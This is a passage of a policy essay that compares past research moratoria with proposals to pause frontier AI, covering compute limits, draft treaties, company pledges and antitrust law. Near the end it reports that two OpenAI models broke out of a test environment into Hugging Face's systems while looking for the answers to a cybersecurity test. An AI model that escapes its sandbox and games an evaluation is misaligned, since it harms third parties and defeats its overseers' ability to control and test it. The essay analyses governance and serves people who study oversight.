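The pause had no fixed end date and lasted 38 months. It ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department issued P3CO, a framework for reviewing such experiments before funding them. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) explicitly links the two events. The pause ended in an orderly way, but the framework was then rarely used. By 2024, reviewers had examined only four projects under it, two of which had been subject to the pause.

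Four is a small number for a policy that took three years to write. Few scientists may have proposed dangerous experiments, or the definition may have let too many through. The Congressional Research Service (2022) noted that people used three overlapping terms for the research interchangeably, although two were meant only for a small, especially risky subset.

The same problem returned after President Trump's Executive Order 14292, issued in May 2025, on "dangerous" gain-of-function research. NIH asked its infectious disease institute for a list of projects that might fall under the definition. Staff there compiled one, then removed the projects they thought didn't qualify. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, according to an NIH statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered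 for Pause*. The staff may have been right about the science, but whoever applies a vague definition decides how much of a moratorium takes effect. Grace found that several leaders of the recombinant DNA debate had noticed scientists judging their own experiments safe and other people's risky.

### Heritable genome editing, 2015 to the present

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos, so that a child can pass the change on. In 2015 Edward Lanphier, who ran a gene-editing company, and several co-authors asked scientists to agree not to do it. Medical Brief's *'Don’t edit the human germ line' call* reports that they thought the risks too high and the benefits too slight. They also feared a public backlash against gene therapies that affect only the patient.

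The call for a moratorium did not prevent the first births from edited embryos. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui told an international summit that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. He Jiankui wanted credit for the births, so he had reason to announce them. A clinic that wanted only paying customers could keep such births secret, because no one can detect the genetic change without testing the child.

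In March 2019, specialists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium only on using gene-edited cells or embryos to make children. They also wanted an international framework to govern the practice (Genetic Literacy Project, *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing*, 2019). In May 2025, three organisations of gene-therapy scientists and companies asked for a ten-year global halt (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025).

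The 2025 call has no legal force, according to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*. National laws do more to prevent heritable editing. Flinn (2025), in *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*, notes that the United States, countries across Europe and much of the rest of the world already ban it. The danger is that somebody will attempt it where the law is weaker. By November 2025 the three organisations were restating their position because of news about companies trying to make heritable editing seem normal, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

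Laboratory work continues in the meantime. In June 2026 ISCT drew attention to a report that a newer technique, base editing, had fixed some mutations in human embryos and created others. A moratorium should allow time to gather this kind of evidence. The conditions for ending the halt are less clear. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) opposes heritable editing for "at least the next 10 years" and also calls for a moratorium until strong ethical and legal frameworks exist. If ten years pass without those frameworks, people could disagree about whether the moratorium should end, and the six-month period in the 2023 letter left room for the same dispute.

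### Which features went with success

A moratorium can succeed because people keep to it or because something useful replaces it. The table compares the four cases on five features that might explain why their success differed.

| | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear tests | Gain-of-function | Heritable editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small community | Yes | Three governments, with France outside | Yes | No |
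| One main funder | Yes, in the US | No | Yes | No |
| Low commercial stakes | At first | Yes, but high military stakes | Yes | No longer |
| Visible breaches | If published | In the air, but not reliably underground | To the funder | Only if someone reveals them |
| Rule ready to replace the stop | Within a day | No | After three years | No |
| Result | Kept, then replaced by guidelines | Kept for almost three years, then abandoned | Ended with a review that few projects went through | Broken in 2018 |

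Having a replacement rule is most clearly associated with an orderly ending. Both moratoria that had a replacement rule ended by decision, while the nuclear moratorium, which had none, collapsed. Some of this association may be coincidence or reverse causation, since people who can agree on a rule probably disagreed less to begin with. In the gain-of-function case, a replacement rule was ready but changed little.

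Scientists followed the 1974 moratorium before anyone had threatened their grants. NIH funding became important only later, when the guidelines had to be enforced. In 2014 the government could use its funding to impose a pause without passing a law, but the pause applied only to laboratories it funded.

The test moratorium failed even though only three governments had to keep it, because each feared falling behind the others militarily. The visibility of a breach did not deter the Soviet Union from resuming tests, but it let the United States respond within two weeks.

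The role of low commercial stakes is harder to judge. The gene-therapy companies that want to halt heritable editing have a business reason, because a scandal could damage the treatments they sell. Companies can therefore support a moratorium on something they do not need, but they are much more likely to oppose one on their main product.

### Whether these cases carry over to AI

Rogers, who reported from Asilomar in 1975, saw the 2023 letter as the second of its kind in the history of science (*We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*, 2023). The letters are similar, but Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work for later controversies. In 1974 scientists raised the alarm about their own work before an entrenched opposition had formed. Berg wrote that newer disputes often involve economic self-interest and ethical conflicts that are nearly impossible to reconcile, and that a conference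 on them would end in acrimony. He was thinking of stem cells and genetically modified crops, but his point about economic self-interest applies at least as strongly to companies whose main product is AI. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, also suspects that voluntary agreement would be harder today because competition and commercial pressure have grown and fields are larger.

Boyer and Cohen signed the 1974 letter although it restricted their own work, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are not among the prominent signatories of the 2023 letter. The 1974 letter also described the experiments it ruled out in terms that any molecular biologist could apply, but the 2023 letter's phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" gave AI developers no such test.

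Other scholars think the precedent still supports limits on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept bans on research when they are not sure they can contain new threats. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses Asilomar to argue that strict controls need not stop research, and points to decades of recombinant DNA work without a documented public health incident. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) concludes from the history of the first NIH guidelines that scientists can regulate themselves, even though the laboratory accidents of 2014 seem to suggest otherwise.

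The first of these arguments is the strongest. Researchers in 1974 gave up valuable experiments because of a danger that nobody had demonstrated, which refutes the claim that scientists never stop before a disaster. The safety record is weaker evidence, since the experiments would probably have been harmless under looser rules too.

Some of the contrasts that Grace drew in 2015 between AI and recombinant DNA have also weakened. At that time, most work on AI risk concerned dangers at least fifteen years away, and AI researchers rarely led it, while the molecular biologists were worried about experiments they had already planned. Amodei now fears serious harm within 6 to 12 months, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked for the means to slow down. In urgency and in support from inside the field, AI looks more like recombinant DNA in 2026 than it did in 2015 or 2023, but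 the commercial stakes have become less similar.

For rivalry between states, the nuclear case is the closer comparison. Many researchers already use it, according to the review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), and they tend to treat the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international body, as a warning. One lesson they draw is that rivals will not see an agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A moratorium on AI training would also be harder to verify than the moratorium on nuclear tests, because a nuclear explosion in the air spreads fallout that other countries can measure, while a training run inside a data centre leaves no such trace.

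## Choosing what stops, for how long and what ends it

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the nuclear powers went on testing underground. A pause by AI developers can similarly shift work to activities it doesn't cover. Developers train models, look for better algorithms, use their newest model to help build the next one, and release models to the public, and a pause can stop any of these while the others continue.

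### Training runs and the algorithms behind them

A ban on training runs above a compute threshold stops developers from making models more capable by making them bigger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for a "Compute Pause Button" of this kind. Large runs are fairly easy to find because they need so much hardware. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though a few chips are enough to run the model afterwards.

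The ban does not restrict smaller training runs or any existing model, even a dangerous one. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore treats training, post-training and inference (running a finished model) as three activities that authorities may need to restrict separately.

A fixed threshold also becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and the law bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves a hundredfold margin. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a developer can legally train that model after about 4.2 years. If it falls sixtyfold a year, this takes less than 14 months.

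A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but would then have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If training efficiency triples each year, then two years later the same sixteen chips could produce an equally capable model in under three months. Barnett expects limits on compute to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip is ever enough for training.

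The speed of this erosion is very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models with similar training compute and found yearly gains of 0.1 to 1.6 points on its capability scale. A cap on compute might itself slow the erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two innovations account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both help large training runs more than small ones. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that researchers also need compute to test their ideas. These are good reasons to doubt that small, legal runs would improve threefold every year, but AI systems that do research could raise the rate.

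The direct remedy is to stop research on better algorithms as well. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some such limit. It could still let people use existing models and work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. However, algorithm research is harder to find than a large data centre. Researchers can move to a country that does not cooperate, and governments may refuse to let inspectors into classified programmes. Barnett is somewhat reassured that few people can advance frontier AI, because a government that hired many of them for a secret project would probably attract attention. This will no longer help once AI systems can do the research.

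### New models inside and outside the company

A pause can also stop developers from using their newest models to build the next ones. The AI Futures Project suggests that capability research should use only models that are at least nine months old. According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks that AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about a fifth as long as the newest model can. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which at the same rate reduces task length by only about 8%.

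Such a lag slows the feedback between one model and the next but does not stop it, because human researchers keep working and each new model eventually becomes old enough to use. Gan notes that a regulator would have to observe which model the researchers are using to enforce the rule. This is difficult because a company may run its old and new models on the same chips.

A ban on public release keeps a dangerous model away from criminals and prevents people from downloading copies that nobody can recall, but the developer can still use the model. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave access to about 40 organisations, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The month before, Anthropic had polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much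 with the model as without any AI. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat smaller, but a pause on releases alone would have left its researchers with most of it.

A release ban also fails if someone steals the weights. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and Barnett notes that nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Stopping a dangerous model before it is trained is therefore much easier than containing it afterwards.

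Exceptions make any pause harder to check. Gan points out that if all research stops, the regulator only has to confirm that no chips are training or improving models. An exception for safety research brings back the problem of telling safety work from capability work, but the exception is probably worth the trouble.

### The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues

The most detailed plan for a developer pause is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher, Barnett and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. It is a draft treaty of fifteen articles, meant to delay superintelligence for decades if necessary. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in every other country.

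The treaty limits both training and the hardware for it:

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training below those limits | Above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only listed methods |
| Training | Up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent, about $500,000 worth in 2025 | Only in declared facilities under monitoring |

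Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 21 times as much compute as the highest limit allows. Scher and colleagues set the limit that low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and to leave a margin for algorithms that get more out of the same compute. Better algorithms may already have used up part of that margin. At the rates of algorithmic progress Barnett cites, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP a year after publication would achieve what took between 3 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year earlier.

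The treaty's technical body could lower the limits at once in an emergency. After thirty days, the change would need the approval of an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The technical body could also allow larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to protect the limits on training. The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, spread training across unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips. The technical body would sort this work into research that governments must monitor and research they must ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946,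 under which some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone produces it. They estimate that top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, but chipmakers employ around a million people, so the rules on chip research could affect many more people.

The draft treaty would let people go on using existing AI models, which makes it easier to accept. Scher and colleagues justify this permission by saying that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. That was no longer true in 2026, according to Anthropic's account of its own work. A government that adopted the draft now would also have to restrict what people do with existing models, and Scher and colleagues warn that this would need more intrusive checks.

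Enforcement escalates in steps:

1. A country that suspects a breach notifies the other country, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. The Executive Council can order an inspection, and the inspected country must open the site within 24 hours.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, and call for sanctions.
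4. As a last resort, countries may take "protective actions" such as cyberattacks, seizing chips or bombing data centres. The other members promise not to retaliate. This applies to countries outside the treaty too.

The Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. The draft allows a country to take protective action on its own evidence, which the Council reviews afterwards. If the United States or China cheated on a large scale, the other's last resort would therefore be to attack it. That threat might deter cheating, but it could also start a war between nuclear powers.

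The treaty has no end date. A country may leave after twelve months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, but it must first hand over its large chip clusters or make them unusable. Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions: a years-long record of success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. These conditions appear only in the explanatory text. Under the articles, the restrictions last until the United States and China agree to change them.

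### What starts a pause and what ends it

A pause can start on a fixed date, when a model fails a safety test, or when a named body decides it should. A fixed date is the easiest to apply but doesn't depend on what models can do.

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would study the problem, add safeguards, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could be voluntary, contractual or compulsory. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists such a pause among the ways AI companies could cooperate, and warns that fear of antitrust law may deter them.

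Several companies have since made promises of this kind about their own models. In its safety framework, Meta commits to stop developing a model if it reaches a critical level of risk that the company cannot reduce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave this commitment a score of 50%, partly because Meta did not explain in detail how it would stop development or when it would withdraw a model already in use. A promise by one company also leaves its competitors free to continue, which is the problem Alaga and Schuett wanted to solve.

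Tests do not always produce a clear pass or fail. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 some developers could not rule out that further testing would show a new model was over a danger threshold. A rule that starts a pause only after a definite failure would let such a model through. Requiring developers to pause until they can show that the model is below the threshold would be safer but would cause more false alarms. Testing during training also helps, because a model tested only at the end already exists by the time it fails. The draft treaty lets its technical body halt an approved training run if the unfinished model shows worrying abilities.

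A named body can weigh evidence that no single test covers. But companies and governments can lobby it, and they may reject its judgement when a lot of money is at stake.

The same three choices are available for ending a pause. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none sets criteria for ending the treaty altogether. They mostly deal with how a country may leave before the treaty's aim has been achieved.

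Finke rates a fixed end date as easy to verify and well supported by precedent, but as a poor guide to whether the danger has passed. Developers who expect the restrictions to lapse can also prepare for a burst of activity afterwards. Another option is to end the pause after a period without AI incidents. That is easy to check, but someone who wants to prolong the pause could cause an incident on purpose, and a few years without incidents from weaker models are little evidence that stronger ones are safe.

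Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for ending a pause, but one of the hardest to judge. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test questions. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If a body had lifted a pause after the first result, the public challenge would have shown that its decision was premature.

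Finke recommends limiting training compute for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the member countries could not agree on them, they could end the agreement or extend it by two years. A country could leave with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest data-centre construction has taken so far, so that members could react if an outsider started to catch up. The plan postpones the hardest decision, which is how to set the conditions for relaxing the limit. That is reasonable when restrictions are already in force and people still have a lot to learn.

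The two plans differ most in what happens if countries disagree. Under Finke's plan an extension needs agreement, so a country that wants to resume development only has to refuse. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the restrictions continue until the United States and China both agree to relax them. This default will probably matter at least as much as the list of conditions, because countries are likely to still disagree about the risk when they decide whether to continue the restrictions.

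### Anthropic's conditional offer

In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic favours having the option to slow frontier development or pause it temporarily. Many readers took the paper as a call for a worldwide pause, but Anthropic says only that it expects it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Several well-resourced companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic could stop alone at once, but argues that this would mostly change which company leads.

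Recursive self-improvement is the reason for the offer, but the paper's evidence shows that it would be hard to use as a trigger. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic also looked at 129 cases in which its researchers had made a poor choice. Its best model in April suggested a better next step than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

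According to Fudan University, Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry's claims, called the paper a "bait and switch" because most of this evidence concerns programming tools that people supervise. His description of the evidence is fair, and Anthropic agrees that people still set the direction of research. But if AI takes over research one task at a time, self-improvement will have no clear start date, so a pause would need a measurable trigger, such as the share of research decisions that people no longer make.

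The paper does not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide, although Anthropic itself holds that a credible pause requires settling these points. In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Jungpil Hahn of the National University of Singapore asks, "a pause toward what, exactly?" Hahn wants to know what alignment research would have to achieve and how well people would need to understand AI systems before development could resume, and who would check.

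Hahn is right about the gap, but a company preparing to sell shares should not fill it alone. A more serious problem is that the offer doesn't require Anthropic to change anything until somebody builds a way to verify a pause. Five days after publishing the paper, Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was consistent with its offer, since no other company had agreed to stop. Every other developer could make the same offer and keep developing models too.

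### A specimen clause

A clause that answers all five questions might read as follows. Its limits come from Scher and colleagues, and its five-year term comes from Finke.

1. From the day the United States and China ratify this agreement, nobody may train a new general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or give an existing one more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. Nobody may use AI to make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. A Board appointed by the member countries lowers both limits every year to offset better algorithms. All other uses of existing models remain legal.
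2. These rules bind every person, company and public authority in the member countries, including the armed forces.
3. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips or the equivalent declares them and admits the Board's inspectors. The Board decides by majority whether a breach has occurred, and the accused country has no vote. The owner then shuts down the chips within 24 hours. If the owner does not, the other members impose sanctions.
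4. Developers spend at least a quarter of their computing power on safety research and publish the results. Within two years, the Board publishes the detailed tests it will use under point 5.
5. The stop lasts five years. During that time, the Board may ask two independent teams to spend six months trying to make the most capable existing model escape its developer's control. If both teams fail, the Board raises the limits threefold and orders new tests before raising them again. After five years the stop ends, unless two thirds of the members, including the United States and China, vote to extend it for two more.

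The test in point 5 is the weakest part. The Board would use the teams' results from an existing model to allow one that hasn't been built yet. Two teams could also miss a weakness that a larger number of people would find in days. Raising the limits only threefold at a time keeps each new model fairly close to the last one tested, but nobody can yet predict which abilities a model will gain from three times as much training.

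## Getting competing companies to slow down together

A treaty binds companies only once governments have ratified it. Companies could act sooner by agreeing among themselves to slow down, but each does better if the others slow down first.

### Why a company that pauses alone loses ground

A developer that stops training still has to pay for its staff and chips while its rivals release better models. Its customers, investors and researchers may move to those rivals. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei's remark that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the leader could lose its lead by pausing even briefly.

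The table shows the choice facing two such companies, A and B. The numbers are invented. Each one combines a company's profits and its share of the danger, and a higher number is better for the company.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If company B pauses, company A gets a payoff of 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore continues whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 1 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

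The outcome can change if the companies are more afraid of the technology. Suppose a company that races ahead alone gets 2 instead of 4, because it doubts that it could control what it built. A now does better to pause if B pauses, and to continue if B continues. Each company wants to pause if it can be sure the other will too, so a reliable way to check that both have paused may be all they need.

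If A still got the original 4 points for continuing while B paused, checking would not be enough. Each company would still gain by breaking the agreement, so there would also have to be a penalty. If a company lost 2 points for continuing, A would get 2 instead of 4 by continuing when B paused, and −1 instead of 1 when B also continued. A would then do better by pausing in both cases.

Anthropic's offer to pause if the other leading developers verifiably do the same would make sense for a company that gets 2. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic sees its position that way, and other companies may see theirs differently. One developer that thinks the danger is small could break up a pause that all the others want.

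### Company promises from 2023 to 2026

The earliest company promises to pause were conditional. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that December, ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained critical after safeguards. These promises were easy to make because a company that kept its safeguards up to date would never have to stop. But each company ran its own tests, judged the results and could rewrite its policy.

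In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitments to pause from its policy. It argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others went on. This is the situation in the top right cell of the table, and the argument was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitments. By 2026 the company was much more likely to have to act on them. Two months after the change, it had a model that it was unwilling to release to the public.

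### The July statement and the Hugging Face breach

*Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees of the AI companies and published on 28 July 2026, said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. It asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technical methods and rules that would make it possible "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

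Besides Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the signatories include OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. But support was uneven. When the list had 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Amodei is the only chief executive among the first twenty people listed.

Signing did not commit any company to anything, and those who added comments did so in a personal capacity. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as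 saying "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support them.

The statement came shortly after the security breach that Amodei later gave as one of his reasons for slowing down. According to Nolan, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the breach to its own testing.

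The breach made it harder to argue that each company could manage its own risks. The victim was another company, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, and OpenAI was slow to realise what its models had done. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it.

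### Amodei's three steps and the White House Accord

In his September essay, Amodei proposed a plan in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like that of an employee, the means to check its safety work. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
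3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the second step would slow several companies down together, and Anthropic cannot take it alone. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, both responded favourably, according to Karpf. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reported that within a week both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that they wanted to slow development to improve safety. If each company would pause if it were sure the others would too, such announcements are useful, because each company can learn from them what the others want. But anyone can make one without following through, as Musk showed by signing the 2023 letter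 and then launching xAI.

The government's response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact providing for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump compared it to a constitution but called it only "morally binding". Nobody can sue a company for breaking such a promise, and the pact only vaguely mentions future "laws or regulations".

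The accord does not require anyone to slow down. Basu sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei told reporters it was "a start", and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If all six companies let outside evaluators in, the accord could provide some of the checking that a joint pause would need, though it sets no penalty for breaking one.

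### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic had already begun to slow down by itself. It had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasons. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and mainly needed to protect the new model's weights better and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

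It has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block harmful requests. Constantin reports that some launches were delayed as a result, and that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

When Anthropic finishes training a model that pushes the frontier forward, it will now wait 14 days before using that model in research on more capable successors. Amodei calls this wait an experiment and may lengthen it. He wants Congress to impose a longer wait on the whole industry, starting at perhaps 60 to 90 days.

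Over the preceding months, Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams. They will stay there indefinitely. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are now following, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. These transfers may set Anthropic back more than the other measures, because they take experienced people away from the work that keeps it ahead.

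#### How much time these measures gain

The AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland gets this figure from the group's model of how AI development speeds up as AI takes over the research. The model produces a wide range of possible futures, and Lifland thinks the median slightly underestimates the delay.

The figure is so low because Anthropic has delayed pretraining but not the rest of its research. During the six weeks, its researchers can keep looking for better methods with their existing AI models and chips, and the January training run can use whatever they find. The run starts 42 days late, but in the forecasting model only about 5 to 7% of that time is permanently lost. If Anthropic had also stopped all its capability research, the delay could have been close to the full six weeks.

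A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to every new model. Lifland gives these median delays on the assumption that a wait remains in force throughout the period when AI takes over AI research:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

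In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. They estimated a delay of 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. The effect is limited because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

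All these estimates depend on one group's view of how much AI speeds up its own development. They measure only the delay in capabilities, not any improvement in security. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as before.

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel has suggested a stricter version of the waiting period, in which the clock starts only when the company releases the model to the public. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises his argument that releasing a powerful model is risky but using it to build its successor is riskier, so a company that does not trust its safeguards enough to release a model should not use it for research either. The rule would immediately constrain Anthropic, which has paused general releases because its safeguards against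 misuse are not good enough, but whose own rule lets it use an unreleased model for research after 14 days. But Patel's rule would also give companies a reason to release dangerous models early to start the clock.

#### Whether the delay is a real sacrifice

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", and Anthropic's speed lends this some support. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, losing six weeks of work would be like losing about twelve weeks a year earlier, though Anthropic is not losing six weeks of work.

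Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after they began trading. This is poor evidence that the delay costs nothing, because other news may have affected the price. Nolan mentions that unconfirmed rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could know that Anthropic had not just finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose this. A whistleblower might reveal an outright lie, but few employees would risk their jobs to reveal that Anthropic was describing its ordinary schedule as a sacrifice. Embedded evaluators would be better placed to find out, if Anthropic let them see its earlier training plans and publish what they found.

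### A shared limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. More capable models generally have lower perplexity. Developers would promise not to go below a certain level until people had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

This is closer to a true moratorium than anything in the White House Accord. It specifies what would stop and what kind of progress would end the stop, although Pachocki has not yet set the level or the milestone. He acknowledges that companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare, that the measure does not show what a model can do, and that models can improve in ways unrelated to pretraining. No one knows how low perplexity can go.

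Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could cheat. For example, a company could build a highly capable model that never used the letter Z, so that it predicted ordinary text badly and appeared to be within the limit. They think a perplexity limit would do some good but prefer other ways of pacing, such as capping the computing power that companies use for AI research.

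Antitrust law may also prohibit competitors from agreeing to any shared limit, though a company may decide by itself to hold a model back, as Anthropic did in November.

### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States. Courts rule some agreements between competitors illegal, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without examining the reasons for them. They judge other agreements by their overall effect on competition. A promise by the leading developers to hold back better models looks much like a limit on output, even if its purpose is safety.

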